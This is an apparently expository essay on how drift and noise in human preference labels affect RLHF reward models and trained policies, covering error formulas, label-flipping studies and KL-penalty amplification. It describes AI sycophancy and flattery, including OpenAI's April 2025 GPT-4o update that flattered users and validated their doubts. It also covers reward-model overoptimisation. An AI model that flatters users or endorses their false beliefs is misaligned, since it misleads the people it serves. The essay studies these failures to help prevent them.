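Suppose a share p* of raters would choose answer A on the date the developer cares about. The labels come from raters who choose A with probability p = p* + b, where b is the shared shift. In the earlier labelling campaign, support for A rose from 60 to 70 percent, so the pooled labels had p = 65 percent. For a developer who wanted the final preferences, p* was 70 percent and b was −5 points.

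Count a label for A as 1 and a label for B as 0. A single label misses p by 1 − p when the rater chooses A and by p when the rater chooses B, so its average squared error around p is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging n independent labels divides this by n. To get the error relative to the target p*, write p̂ for the share of labels that favour A. It misses the target by (p̂ − p) + b. If we square this sum and average over all the sets of labels the developer might have collected, the cross term 2b(p̂ − p) vanishes, because p̂ errs upwards as much as downwards. This leaves

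expected squared error = b² + p(1 − p)/n.

Only the second term contains n, and the two terms are equal when n = p(1 − p)/b². When the choice is nearly even, p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so a shift of five percentage points equals the random error at 100 labels, a shift of two points at 625, and a shift of one point at 2,500. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the expected squared error.

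| Labels | No shift | 1-point shift | 2-point shift | 5-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 625 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 64,832 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Premise 3 is right for one label, because correcting a five-point shift would reduce the typical error only from 50.2 to 50.0 points, which is not worth the trouble. With 2,500 labels, the same correction would reduce it from 5.1 points to 1.0.

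Real preference datasets are much larger than 2,500 labels. The last row of the table gives the size of the summary dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, mention datasets of 16,000 comparisons for OpenAI's WebGPT and 2.9 million for Meta's Llama 2. If every label in a dataset measured the same choice probability, the random error would be about 0.4 points for WebGPT and 0.03 points for Llama 2.

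A shift can exceed the random error and still be too small to matter. With 2.9 million labels, a shift of a tenth of a point would be three times the random error, yet it would move an even choice only from 50 to 50.1 percent. More labels stop helping after the crossover, but whether the remaining shift does any harm depends on how it affects training.

### Why reward models tolerate random errors

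InstructGPT worked well although its labelers disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, which seems to support premise 3. But tolerance of random errors does not imply tolerance of drift. Suppose that a fraction e of labels come out reversed at random. A label for A then comes either from a rater who chose A or from a reversed choice of B, so the probability of a label for A becomes

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), which means that p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

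When labels flip at random, every choice probability moves closer to 50 percent. If a fifth of them flip, each probability's distance from 50 percent shrinks to 0.6 of what it was, so 70 percent becomes 62 and 60 percent becomes 56. The same answer still gets most of the labels, and with enough labels the reward model will score it higher.

The drift survives random flips in the same way. A rise from 60 to 70 percent in preferences becomes a rise from 56 to 62 percent in the labels. The shift shrinks from ten points to six and the final lead over an even split from 20 points to 12, so the shift is still half the lead. On the log-odds scale this is only approximately true, since flips shrink a small shift more than the lead when one answer is strongly preferred. Random flips do delay the crossover, because a five-point shift in preferences becomes a three-point shift in the labels. The random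 error then takes 278 labels, instead of 100, to fall to the size of the shift.

A developer who knows e can undo the shrinking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that replaces the usual loss with

[(1 − e) × (loss for the recorded label) − e × (loss for the reversed label)] / (1 − 2e).

On average, this correction restores the loss that the original labels would have given. It also restores any drift to its full size, because it assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions.

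Experiments with real preference data mostly agree with the formula. Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of the training pairs. They concluded that performance held up until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were wrong. With 30 percent reversed, the models kept between 78.9 and 95.4 percent of their best accuracy. At the low end of that range, a model whose best accuracy was 70 percent would fall to about 55 percent, only five points better than guessing.

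As the flips increased, the models' predicted probabilities clustered around 50 percent, as the formula implies. Shen and colleagues therefore attribute the tolerance to models becoming less certain rather than reversing their predictions. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so the loss of certainty barely affects it.

Later experiments show the same pattern in newer models:

- Wu flipped labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, and trained two models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10 percent of labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers fell by half at 16.3 percent flips for one model and 32.6 percent for the other. The formula puts the halving of a lead in probability at 25 percent.
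- *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after replacing some labels with arbitrary ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84.3 percent to 80.4 with a quarter of the labels arbitrary and to 75.7 with half. An arbitrary choice between two options is right half the time, so the last figure corresponds roughly to flipping a quarter of the labels.
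- In *PaTaRM* (2025), a Bradley-Terry reward model performed no better than chance once half of the labels were flipped. The factor 1 − 2e is then zero, and the labels carry no information.

More labels can make up for random errors as long as e is below one half. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels differed from those a noiseless rater would have given. The trend the researchers had found with noiseless labels persisted, although the fit was slightly looser. They suspect that averaging out the noise takes additional labels.

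### Errors that all point the same way

Randomly reversed labels leave the direction of a preference intact, but errors that favour one feature can reverse it. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on HH-RLHF with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary DPO reached 63.3 percent accuracy with the original labels. Reversing 40 percent of the labels at random lowered accuracy to 57.0 percent, while reversing only 10 percent according to length, so that the data favoured shorter answers, lowered it to 51.7 percent.

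The 11.6-point fall is larger than the share of labels changed. The model probably learned a general preference for short answers and applied it to pairs whose labels were unchanged. Methods designed for random noise did not reliably help. Once the length-based flips reached 20 percent, Dr. DPO, which models noise explicitly, did worse than ordinary DPO.

This is a much larger shift than the drift in any comparison discussed so far. Reversing 10 percent of labels, all in favour of the shorter answer, can raise its share from 45 to 55 percent, a shift of 0.4 in log-odds. The experiment shows that the direction of errors can matter more than their number, but not that a shift of one or two points would cause comparable damage.

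Wu also found that the effect of label errors depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it largely intact. This is better evidence about what happens when every close pair is mislabeled than about ordinary noise. Real raters are most inconsistent on close pairs, but raters who pick at random on a close pair give the less popular answer only about half the time, and Wu reversed every label in the group.

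### Averaging when each pair has one label

In the error formula, n is the number of labels on one question, but developers rarely ask the same question many times. As Xu, Santosh and Plank note in *Position* (2025), the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per example or keep only a consensus label. So for most individual pairs, n is 1 and the random error is very large.

A reward model averages across similar pairs, so it can learn a preference even when each pair is labelled only once. For example, if raters choose the shorter answer in 5,500 of 10,000 pairs that differ in length, the model can learn that they like brevity. For a feature such as length, the effective sample size is roughly the number of labels on pairs that differ in that feature. Almost every pair differs in length, so the random error shrinks quickly as labels accumulate, and a shift in how raters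 value length soon exceeds it.

Other features are rare. Suppose that in one pair in a thousand, one answer tells the user to see a doctor and the other does not. A dataset of 64,832 comparisons contains about 65 such pairs, which gives a random error of about six points. Even a five-point shift in raters' preference for such advice would be smaller than that, so premise 3 holds for this feature. At this dataset size, a five-point shift equals the random error when about 0.15 percent of pairs differ in the feature. A two-point shift needs about 1 percent, and a one-point shift about 4 percent.

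These thresholds assume that a reward model averages labels better than it does. Longer answers tend to contain more detail, and a model needs more labels to separate two features that usually occur together. The model also has to group similar pairs together. If it treats medical questions in English and Polish as unrelated, it has fewer labels for each. If it groups too much together, it may apply a shift in one kind of prompt to others where raters' preferences have not changed.

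Some evidence suggests that random error is not the main limit on current reward models. When Shen and colleagues enlarged their training sets, accuracy on RewardBench did not always improve and sometimes got worse. Training on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. If random error had been the main problem, the larger dataset should have had a clear advantage. The remaining error could come from drift, but it could also arise because the dataset lacks the kinds of prompts that the test contains, which more examples of the same kind would not fix either.

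### Raters who share a vendor

Labels are not independent if raters have the same trainer, guidelines or working conditions. To see what this does to the average, suppose that m raters from one vendor judge the same comparison and that any two of their labels have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their labels contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each of which is ρ times as large as a variance. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

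[p(1 − p)/m] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the second factor the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would carry as much information.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies this to a workforce of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with one label per rater and a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 labels give about as much information as 48 independent ones. When preferences are split almost evenly, the typical random error rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points.

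Recruiting more people from the same five vendors would barely help. As the groups grow, the effective sample size approaches, without exceeding, the number of groups divided by ρ, which is 50 independent labels in this example. Recruiting raters from new vendors would raise that limit.

The paper gives these numbers as an illustration and reports that nobody has measured ρ among RLHF raters. If ρ is 0.1, the vendors' choice probabilities on an evenly split question typically lie 16 percentage points from the overall average. This could happen if vendors gave their raters conflicting guidelines, but it seems high for ordinary prompts. If ρ is 0.01, the typical gap would be five points, and the 1,000 labels would be worth about 334.

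Public votes are correlated to some extent. The variance of Chen and colleagues' main estimate rose more than sixfold after allowing for events shared by all Chatbot Arena votes in a week. But that estimate concerned "both are bad" votes, and comparisons between responses may be less sensitive to such events.

The proposed cause of the correlation is also unmeasured. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading disturbing material, may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and the paper cites no direct evidence that strain changes preference labels. If a fifth of the labels came from strained raters, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, the share of all labels favouring that answer would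 rise by 0.2 × 15, or three points.

Correlation changes the random error but not the average shift, so the shift stays at three points whatever ρ is. With an effective sample size of 48, the random error is about seven points, which would hide a three-point shift. But nearly all of that error comes from which five vendors the developer happened to hire. Within the resulting dataset, it behaves like bias, because collecting more labels from the same vendors would not remove it.

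### Whether inconsistent raters lean one way

By definition, random disagreement favours no direction, but raters who contradict themselves might do so more often in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person had rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 cases the person probably had no preference to report, and that in another 14 the person had formed one on the spot. They chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the figures don't show how common such ratings are. The overall rate is also uncertain, because the main analysis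 counts 20 percent of 683 similar pairs as inconsistent, while an appendix counts 55 percent of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold.

Two requests in the PluriHarms ratings each appear twice, in different words. One asks how a security researcher would take apart an app to find its weaknesses. About 22 percent of people rated its two versions more than 30 points apart, but the average rating changed by only 1.1 points, from 48.2 to 49.3. The other asks how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. About 24 percent of people rated its two versions more than 30 points apart, and the average fell by 14.9 points, from 79.6 to 64.7.

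In the first example, the inconsistencies almost cancelled. In the second, about as many people were inconsistent, but they leaned the same way, so recruiting more people would not have removed the 15-point difference. A developer therefore can't tell from the share of people who contradict themselves whether their errors will average out. The two reactor prompts may not be equivalent, since only the first mentions ignoring alarms. The researchers considered them the same request, but acknowledge that such judgments are open to dispute.

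Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistent people also rate differently on average. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected for a random set of that person's ratings.

A ratio well below 1 means that a person rates prompts on the same theme more similarly than prompts in general. People below the median ratio gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than people above it, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average rating was −0.65. The less consistent people were therefore more permissive. Age, politics and other personal traits hardly predicted the ratio, so demographic differences are unlikely to explain this pattern.

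To test the effect on majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. These counts are hard to match with the 18.6 percent of reversed verdicts mentioned earlier. That figure would fit 17 reversals among about 91 prompts, or the combined 28 among about 150. If the second reading is right, keeping only the consistent half reversed about 11 percent of verdicts. Some reversals would also occur with any random half of the raters, because close verdicts change easily when only five people decide.

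### Less room near the top of the scale

Strict raters may look more consistent partly because their ratings are near the end of the scale, where there is less room to vary. Ratings that average 90 out of 100 can have a standard deviation of at most 30 points, compared with 50 points for ratings that average 50.

The inconsistency ratio corrects for much of this by dividing by the variance of the person's own ratings, but some can remain. For example, a lenient rater might give 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 to five prompts about violence, and 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 to five about privacy. If a strict rater ranks all ten the same way but adds 30 points to each, up to the maximum of 100, the strict rater's scores for violence are 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100.

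Averaged over the two themes, the ratio is 0.20 for the lenient rater and 0.18 for the strict one, so the strict rater appears slightly more consistent even though neither has contradicted themselves. The ceiling's effect is small here but could be larger or smaller in real data, so part of the correlation of −0.65 may be an artefact. Very lenient raters would also bunch together at the bottom of the scale.

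A more basic doubt about the ratio is that a high value can mean a rater distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones within a theme. Both raters in the example gave different scores to different prompts, as a careful person should if some prompts are worse than others. Asking the same people to rate the same prompts again would help separate careful distinctions from inconsistency.

Even if the 13-point gap reflects real inconsistency, it concerns how strictly people rate harm. A difference in general strictness, like a change in the general standard, cancels when a rater compares two answers. So the result matters most for developers who train safety models on harm ratings or safe/unsafe labels. It would also matter for ordinary preference labels if inconsistent raters gave less weight to harm when choosing between two answers, but we can't tell that from these ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues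 also leave open whether filtering or reweighting such raters would improve a reward model.

### Averaging people who want different things

Some disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted 100 disagreements from each of two datasets by cause. Raters often disagreed about how an answer should be organised and whether the model should have refused. In some cases, the choice depended on personal taste. Raters also often disagreed about how long an answer should be, although other research had found that preference labels favour long answers overall.

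Xu and colleagues also report that more than 30 percent of examples in the two datasets contained disagreement, and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. The rest may not all be lasting differences, because the researchers sorted the disagreements by reading the answers, and a rater who preferred the longer answer one day might have preferred the shorter one a few days later. The small three-day study described earlier suggests that such changes of mind are common.

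When the differences persist, averaging produces a compromise. Suppose 60 percent of raters like brevity and choose the shorter answer nine times out of ten, while the other 40 percent like detail and choose the shorter answer two times out of ten. Together they choose the shorter answer 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62 percent, of the time. With a million labels, we could estimate that figure to within a tenth of a percentage point, but the reward model would still learn a mild preference for brevity that matches neither group.

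Whether the compromise is an error depends on the developer's goal. If the developer wants the average preference of a population and the raters represent it well, 62 percent is the right answer. If the developer wants to serve each user, more pooled labels will not help, because the model needs information about which kind of user it is answering.

Lasting differences between raters also limit how much a developer can learn from a small team, because labels from the same rater are correlated. In the earlier illustration, raters' choice probabilities had a variance of 0.025, which near an even split means a correlation of 0.1 between two labels from the same rater. If the differences all concerned length, 40 raters, about the size of the InstructGPT team, would provide at most as much information about the taste for length as 400 independent labels (40/0.1), however many comparisons each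 rater judged. The random error would stay above 2.5 points. A drift of one or two points in that taste would therefore be smaller than the error from having hired these 40 people instead of 40 others.

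## How training against a reward model enlarges a small bias

Users see what a language model writes after it has been trained to raise a reward model's scores, not the scores themselves, so a developer who wants to ignore a small shift in the labels needs to know how training changes its effect. In the earlier example about length, a shift of 0.12 in log-odds reversed few majorities and barely changed the reward model's accuracy. After training, the same shift can change how often the language model writes in a particular way by tens of percentage points.

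### The ideal policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before training, and π(y) the probability afterwards. Write λ for the strength of the KL penalty (the β of the first formula for it). Training tries to maximise the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence:

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

Suppose the model is free to give every answer any probability. To find the best choice, define

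π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/λ ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. With this in place of r(y), the quantity to maximise becomes

λ log Z − λ Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π*(y) ).

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The ideal policy is therefore π*, so training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results.

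Suppose the reward model gives d extra points to every answer with a certain feature. Z cancels in a ratio of two probabilities, so the extra reward multiplies the odds that an answer has the feature by exp(d/λ).

### From 53 percent of labels to 73 percent of answers

Suppose users don't care whether an answer opens by praising their question, but 53 percent of the labels favour the answer with praise because many date from a time when raters liked it slightly more. A reward model that fits these labels adds log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12 points, to the score of an answer that opens with praise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses the same figures for this step. If 20 percent of the starting model's answers open with praise, the odds of praise are 0.25. At λ = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.12/0.1), or 3.3, raising them to 0.83, so 45 percent of the trained model's answers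 open with praise.

| λ | Odds multiplied by | Answers with praise after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 73% |
| 0.02 | about 400 | 99% |

A 53 to 47 split means raters are close to indifferent, but a model trained at λ = 0.02 praises nearly everybody. The reward for praise is 0.12 in every row, but its effect on the answers grows as the penalty weakens, because the model then gains more by collecting even a small reward every time. Training would amplify a slight preference that users really had in the same way.

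### Where real training departs from the ideal

The percentages in the table hold only if nothing else in the reward depends on praise. Usually something does, since an answer that opens with a compliment may also be longer or friendlier. The extra 0.12 points still multiply the odds of praise that the rest of the reward would have produced by exp(d/λ). For example, if the rest of the reward would have reduced praise from 20 to 5 percent of answers, the trained model at λ = 0.1 opens 15 percent of its answers with praise.

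The effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score while leaving λ alone gives the same policy as halving λ while leaving the scores alone, so the table can be compared with a real system's penalty settings only if that system's rewards are in log-odds.

Real training also stops short of the ideal policy because model capacity and training time are limited. Training can only reweight what the model already writes, so if praise started at 0.1 percent instead of 20 percent, training at λ = 0.05 would raise it to about 1 percent.

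The shift can also vary between prompts. If the extra reward were 0.24 on half of them and zero on the rest, training at λ = 0.05 would raise the share of answers containing praise to 97 percent on the first half and leave it at 20 percent on the second. The average of 58 percent is lower than with an even shift, but users who sent prompts from the first half would almost always get praise.

### When training strengthens agreement with the user

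Researchers have worked out this theory furthest for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts that contain a false belief, and divide the answers into those that endorse it and those that don't. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and let M₁ and M₀ be the averages of exp(r/λ) over the agreeing and the other answers. Then, under the ideal policy,

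change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/Z.

Training strengthens agreement exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1 percent of the time, so training increases agreement only a little in a model that is confident in its factual answers.

With a strong penalty, exp(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, and the change is approximately p(1 − p)/λ times the difference between the average reward for agreeing and for correcting. The sign of that difference therefore determines the direction of the change. In the praise example with λ = 1, this approximation gives a rise of 1.9 points, compared with the exact figure of 2.0.

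Under a weak penalty, the highest-scoring answers have more influence, and training can make a behavior less common even if its average reward is higher. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and one in ten scores 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training with a penalty weight of λ = 2 raises that to 55 percent. Training at λ = 0.5 lowers it to 15 percent, because the model concentrates on the few corrections that score 3. A developer who knows only that drift has raised the average reward for agreement therefore can't be certain that training under a weak penalty will produce more of it.

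Shapira and colleagues trace the average gap to the labels, where only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the labels are unlimited, the gap equals the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer in those comparisons. This average can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer more often than not. For example, if they preferred it by 60 to 40 in nine tenths of the comparisons and by 1 to 99 in the rest, they would choose it 54 percent of the time, but the average log-odds would be −0.09 and the reward model would slightly penalise agreement.

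A drift of 0.12 towards agreement therefore gives agreement the higher average reward on prompts where the gap was between −0.12 and zero. On prompts where raters clearly prefer the correction, the correction still earns the higher reward. How many prompts fall in that narrow range depends on the dataset. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker when the reward model fits imperfectly. If the choice probabilities range from 10 to 90 percent and the model's estimates are off by three percentage points on average, agreement is guaranteed a reward only when the average log-odds exceed 0.33, though a drift of 0.12 could still have an effect.

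### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such a gap, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and this share was similar regardless of the reward model's size.

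On the other 60 to 70 percent, the reward models mostly favoured the correction, so training should make a model less sycophantic there. A second experiment supports this prediction. The researchers drew N answers from a different model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. In this method, called best-of-N, a larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

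This is decent evidence for the mechanism, though some of the match is expected because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. It is weaker evidence about raters. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two groups of answers, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have scored one group higher for its encouraging style rather than its agreement. They collected no human choices on these prompts, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from preference labels.

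The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers on prompts that contain a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is λ log(M₁/M₀), or zero if M₀ is larger than M₁. If agreeing answers scored higher only because of a shift of 0.12, this penalty would be exactly 0.12, cancelling the shift. Training with the smallest penalty produces the policy closest to the ordinary trained policy among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model.

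Shapira and colleagues prove this but did not test it in training. They cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. A developer would need a reliable detector of agreement, and training against a detector may lead the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. For drift in general, the developer also has to know which feature the labels have come to favour before penalising it.

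### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters favour answers that agree with the prompt more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because people tend to like having their misconceptions confirmed. Nobody has tested this, but thumbs up and thumbs down in a chat app do come from the people who wrote the prompts, and one company has described what happened after it added these ratings to its reward.

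On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. The company believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

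A made-up example shows how such a change can turn a penalty for flattery into a reward. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 0.4. With 90 percent of the weight on the primary signal, flattery lowers the score by 0.23 points. With the weight split evenly, it raises the score by 0.05, although neither signal has changed. At λ = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about 0.01 with the first weighting and by nearly 3 with the second.

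The case is evidence of bias, not drift. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users had come to like agreement more; the company gave more influence to a preference they already had. The account is tentative and contains no measurements, so one can't say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. The case does show that a bias in people's feedback can get past ordinary checks. A small group of users tried the update before launch and seemed to like it, as one would expect if they shared the bias of the users whose thumbs ratings had shaped the reward. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI later said that launching because of the positive signals was a mistake.

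### Random errors become fixed too

A defender of premise 3 can use this argument to support it. The multiplier exp(d/λ) is the same whether the 0.12 points came from a shift in thousands of raters or from chance in a small dataset. Once a developer has fitted one reward model to one dataset, the model's random errors are as constant as any bias. Pan and colleagues also say that reward models tend to memorise erroneous patterns in noisy labels. If optimisation exploits every error in the reward, the distinction between random disagreement and drift seems to lose its importance at the stage where it was supposed to matter.

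Experiments support the first half of this objection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human raters. It labelled up to 90,000 training comparisons, from which they trained smaller reward models, and they then optimised a language model against one of these. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell, which they called overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

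gain = √K × (α − γ log √K),

where K is the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and γ depend on the reward model. The gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher, so the labels contained no random disagreement at all. Limited data and a limited reward model were enough to cause the decline.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to direct preference optimization and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* then examined how much additional labels help. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain closely followed the square root of log M. In the simplest form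 of that law, this 500-fold increase in labels raises the achievable gain by about 40 percent, so random error still matters in large datasets.

It does keep shrinking, however. Gao and colleagues found that more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Going through the same labels four times instead of once made no difference, while four times as many new labels helped substantially. Their simplest model of the process shows why. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the share of any gain in score that is real equals

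variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise).

If the noise has a quarter of the true scores' variance, 80 percent of the gain is real. If four times as many labels cut the noise to a sixteenth of the true scores' variance, the real share rises to 94 percent. This kind of noise wastes effort but never makes the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as ones so long that adding length stops helping.

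Neither study could include a shift shared by the raters, because the same model supplied the labels and scored the results. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that overoptimisation also comes from a mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that their experiments leave this out.

The example about praise can include both kinds of error. When the labels split almost evenly, a log-odds estimate from n independent labels on pairs that differ in praise has a typical random error of 2/√n, by the same formula as before. The table shows how training at λ = 0.05 changes a starting share of 20 percent when the random error is 2/√n below or above zero.

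| Labels on pairs that differ in praise | Typical random error | Share after training, no shift | Share after training, shift of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.5 to 93% | 5 to 99% |
| 278 | 0.12 | 2 to 73% | 20 to 97% |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 10 to 36% | 55 to 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 14 to 27% | 65 to 80% |
| 64,832 | 0.008 | 18 to 23% | 70 to 76% |

With 100 labels, the objection is right. Chance alone can nearly eliminate praise or make it nearly universal, so correcting the shift would help little. With 10,000 labels, the rate of praise stays near 20 percent if there is no shift and rises to about 73 percent if there is one. More labels bring the trained model closer to the raters' average preference during labelling, which includes the shift.

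### Where the objection still wins

A large dataset can have few labels on a particular feature, such as the about 65 labels on advice to see a doctor in the earlier example. With that many labels, the typical random error is 0.25 in log-odds, about twice the shift of 0.12.

There are also many rare features, and training most strongly favors those that the reward model overrates most by chance. Among 1,000 such features, the largest accidental reward would typically be about 0.8. At λ = 0.1, that would multiply the feature's odds by about 3,000 and could take it from 0.05 percent of answers to around 60 percent. This estimate is extreme because real reward models group similar features rather than learning a separate error for each. Still, it is quite possible that accidental rewards for rare features do more harm in an ordinary dataset than a small drift in a common one. In very small datasets,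 all features have this problem. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size they tried predicted hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

A developer in this position should buy more labels first. Looking at drift is most justified for common features, such as length and tone, where the dataset is large and raters are nearly indifferent.

### What keeps the enlargement small

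A stronger KL penalty is the most direct protection. It keeps the model near the reward model's training data, which helps against the reward model's mistakes on unusual answers. But a shared shift is present in that data too, so against it the penalty only limits how far the model moves, and it holds back wanted changes along with unwanted ones. A small movement is also enough to enlarge a bias. Raising praise from 20 to 73 percent requires a KL divergence of about 0.66, roughly what best-of-N uses with four answers, while best-of-N with 1,000 answers uses about 5.9.

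A tight KL limit may even favour the wrong features. In the 2024 experiments on direct alignment, models with a small KL budget relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, but they warn that this may depend on their settings.

Early stopping works if the developer can tell when the answers start to get worse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, recommends early stopping to limit overoptimisation, but notes that direct preference optimization can overoptimise before finishing one pass through the data. Fresh ratings from people whose preferences match the target would reveal the decline, but held-out labels from the original campaign would not if drift caused it, because they contain the same shift as the training data.

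Collecting new labels on the trained model's answers helps more. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds γ√K log k to the gold score if α and γ stay the same. The new labels cover the unusual answers the model has begun to give. They also record current preferences, so if users have become indifferent to praise, the new labels won't train the reward model to favour it.

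If the new labels lean the same way as the old ones, further rounds of training can enlarge the bias. Suppose the developer measures the KL penalty in each round from the latest model instead of the original one. At λ = 0.1, a constant reward of 0.12 for praise then multiplies the odds of praise by 3.3 each round, and praise rises from 20 percent to 45, 73 and 90 percent over three rounds. Praise would have stayed at 45 percent after the first round if the developer had kept measuring from the original model. This compounding matters most when the lean comes from the system itself.

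Other parts of the reward can also outweigh a small bias. If praise lowers an answer's reward by 0.3 points because it wastes the reader's time, a shift of 0.12 in favor of praise still leaves a net loss of 0.18. Training at λ = 0.1 then reduces the share of answers with praise from 20 to 4 percent, compared with 1 percent without the shift. At λ = 0.05, the share falls below 1 percent in both cases. Harder training makes this bias less visible because the reward still favors answers without praise. The same 0.12 points do far more damage where raters have no clear preference to offset them.

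## How to test whether drift in a dataset can be ignored

Two or three percentage points of drift can disappear in training or end up in most of a model's answers, depending on the KL penalty and the rest of the reward. A developer who wants to know whether to ignore drift therefore has to follow it through to the trained model. This takes four steps:

1. Choose the people and the date whose preferences the model should match.
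2. For each feature that matters, estimate the shift b between the choices in the pooled labels and the choices those people would make on that date.
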